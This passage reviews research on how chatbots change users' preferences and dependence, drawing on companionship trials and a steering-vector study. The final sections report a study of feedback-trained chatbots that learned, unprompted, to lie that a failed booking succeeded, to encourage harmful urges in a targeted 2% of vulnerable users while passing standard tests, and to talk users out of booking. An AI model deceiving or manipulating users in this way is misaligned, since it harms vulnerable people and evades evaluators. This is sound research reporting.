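A single conversation can also affect whom people want to talk to next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 944 people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers assigned partners at random, regardless of which kind people had asked for. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The shift appeared both among people who had asked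 for a human and among those who had asked for AI.

This doesn't rule out fixed preferences, because people also rated the chatbot as more supportive after the conversation than they had expected. Someone who has always wanted a supportive listener, and has just learned that a chatbot can be one, will choose AI more often without any change in what they want. As with the two drivers who yield for different reasons, we can't tell from people's choices alone whether their beliefs or their preferences changed.

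### Trials lasting several weeks

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human, and they could say yes to both.

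| Topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The personal-topic group shifted significantly more than the non-personal group on both questions, after adjustment for where people started. The effect therefore depended on what people talked about, not just on using ChatGPT every day. However, participants only reported what they would do, and nobody tracked whom they actually turned to.

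*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same 981 people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Loneliness and chatbot use may have increased each other, but participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could also have caused both. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain either change.

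The strongest evidence that preferences can change comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", with more or less warmth, humour and apparent emotion. They had 2,028 UK adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the versions that avoided forming a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

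Meanwhile, people grew more attached over the month. They became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end of the month, the wish for future AI companionship was also 5.8 points stronger among those who had used these versions. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version they used made no detectable difference to that wish a month later.

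Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted more of the chatbot while enjoying it less, and that this was more common with the relationship-seeking versions. Learning that a chatbot is good company can't easily explain this pattern, which fits a model in which the machine changes what people want better than one with fixed preferences. Kirk and colleagues also found no benefit to emotional or social health from the relationship-seeking versions.

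The trial also gives mixed support to the prediction that influence fades. The chatbot's appeal faded, as the car's influence did in the driving experiments, but its hold on people increased. The difference may arise because the drivers had an incentive to resist the car, whereas someone enjoying a conversation loses nothing they would notice from day to day.

Moderately relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot had the strongest effects, and the most intense version put people off. A linear-quadratic game would have missed this peak because its responses are proportional.

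Influence can also persist because the machine is useful. In the four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged true and false information more accurately with a chatbot's help. But when they judged new items on their own later in the same session, they did worse as the weeks went by. Their accuracy at the start of each session didn't fall in the same way, so they seem to have recovered between sessions without building any lasting skill, a lack that the chatbot's help could hide.

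### When users' feedback trains the chatbot

So far, the machine's rule has stayed the same while people reacted to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people's reactions change the rule. They repeatedly retrained a small language model on its conversations, reinforcing replies that got a thumbs up and discouraging those that got a thumbs down. Other language models simulated the users.

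In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rewarded replies that encouraged those urges. The chatbot learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training.

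Like the nudging car's tactics, these strategies emerged without anyone designing them. In the persuasion game, a developer has to calculate how often the chatbot should lie. Here, ratings shaped the chatbot's behavior instead, which suggests that a company could end up with a manipulative rule without intending to or knowing that it had one.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second task vulnerable, and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to identify the vulnerable users from the background information it received about each user. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This undermines the persuasion game's assumption that people know the rule. A vulnerable user who asked friends how the chatbot behaved, or relied on published tests, would be wrongly reassured. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no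 difference between this chatbot and the original.

Attempts to prevent the problem only partly worked. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour towards users with harmful urges.

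The experiment supports mutual feedback over a longer timescale, in which users' ratings shape the chatbot and the chatbot then shapes its users. This complicates the idea of a fixed leader, because each user faces a rule that is already set, but users as a group helped to set it. The method became unstable over longer conversations, so training covered only one or two exchanges at a time. The results therefore provide little evidence about manipulation that builds up over weeks. Real users might also rate these replies differently from the simulated ones, though the 2% result suggests that the chatbot could learn such replies even if only a small minority rewarded them.
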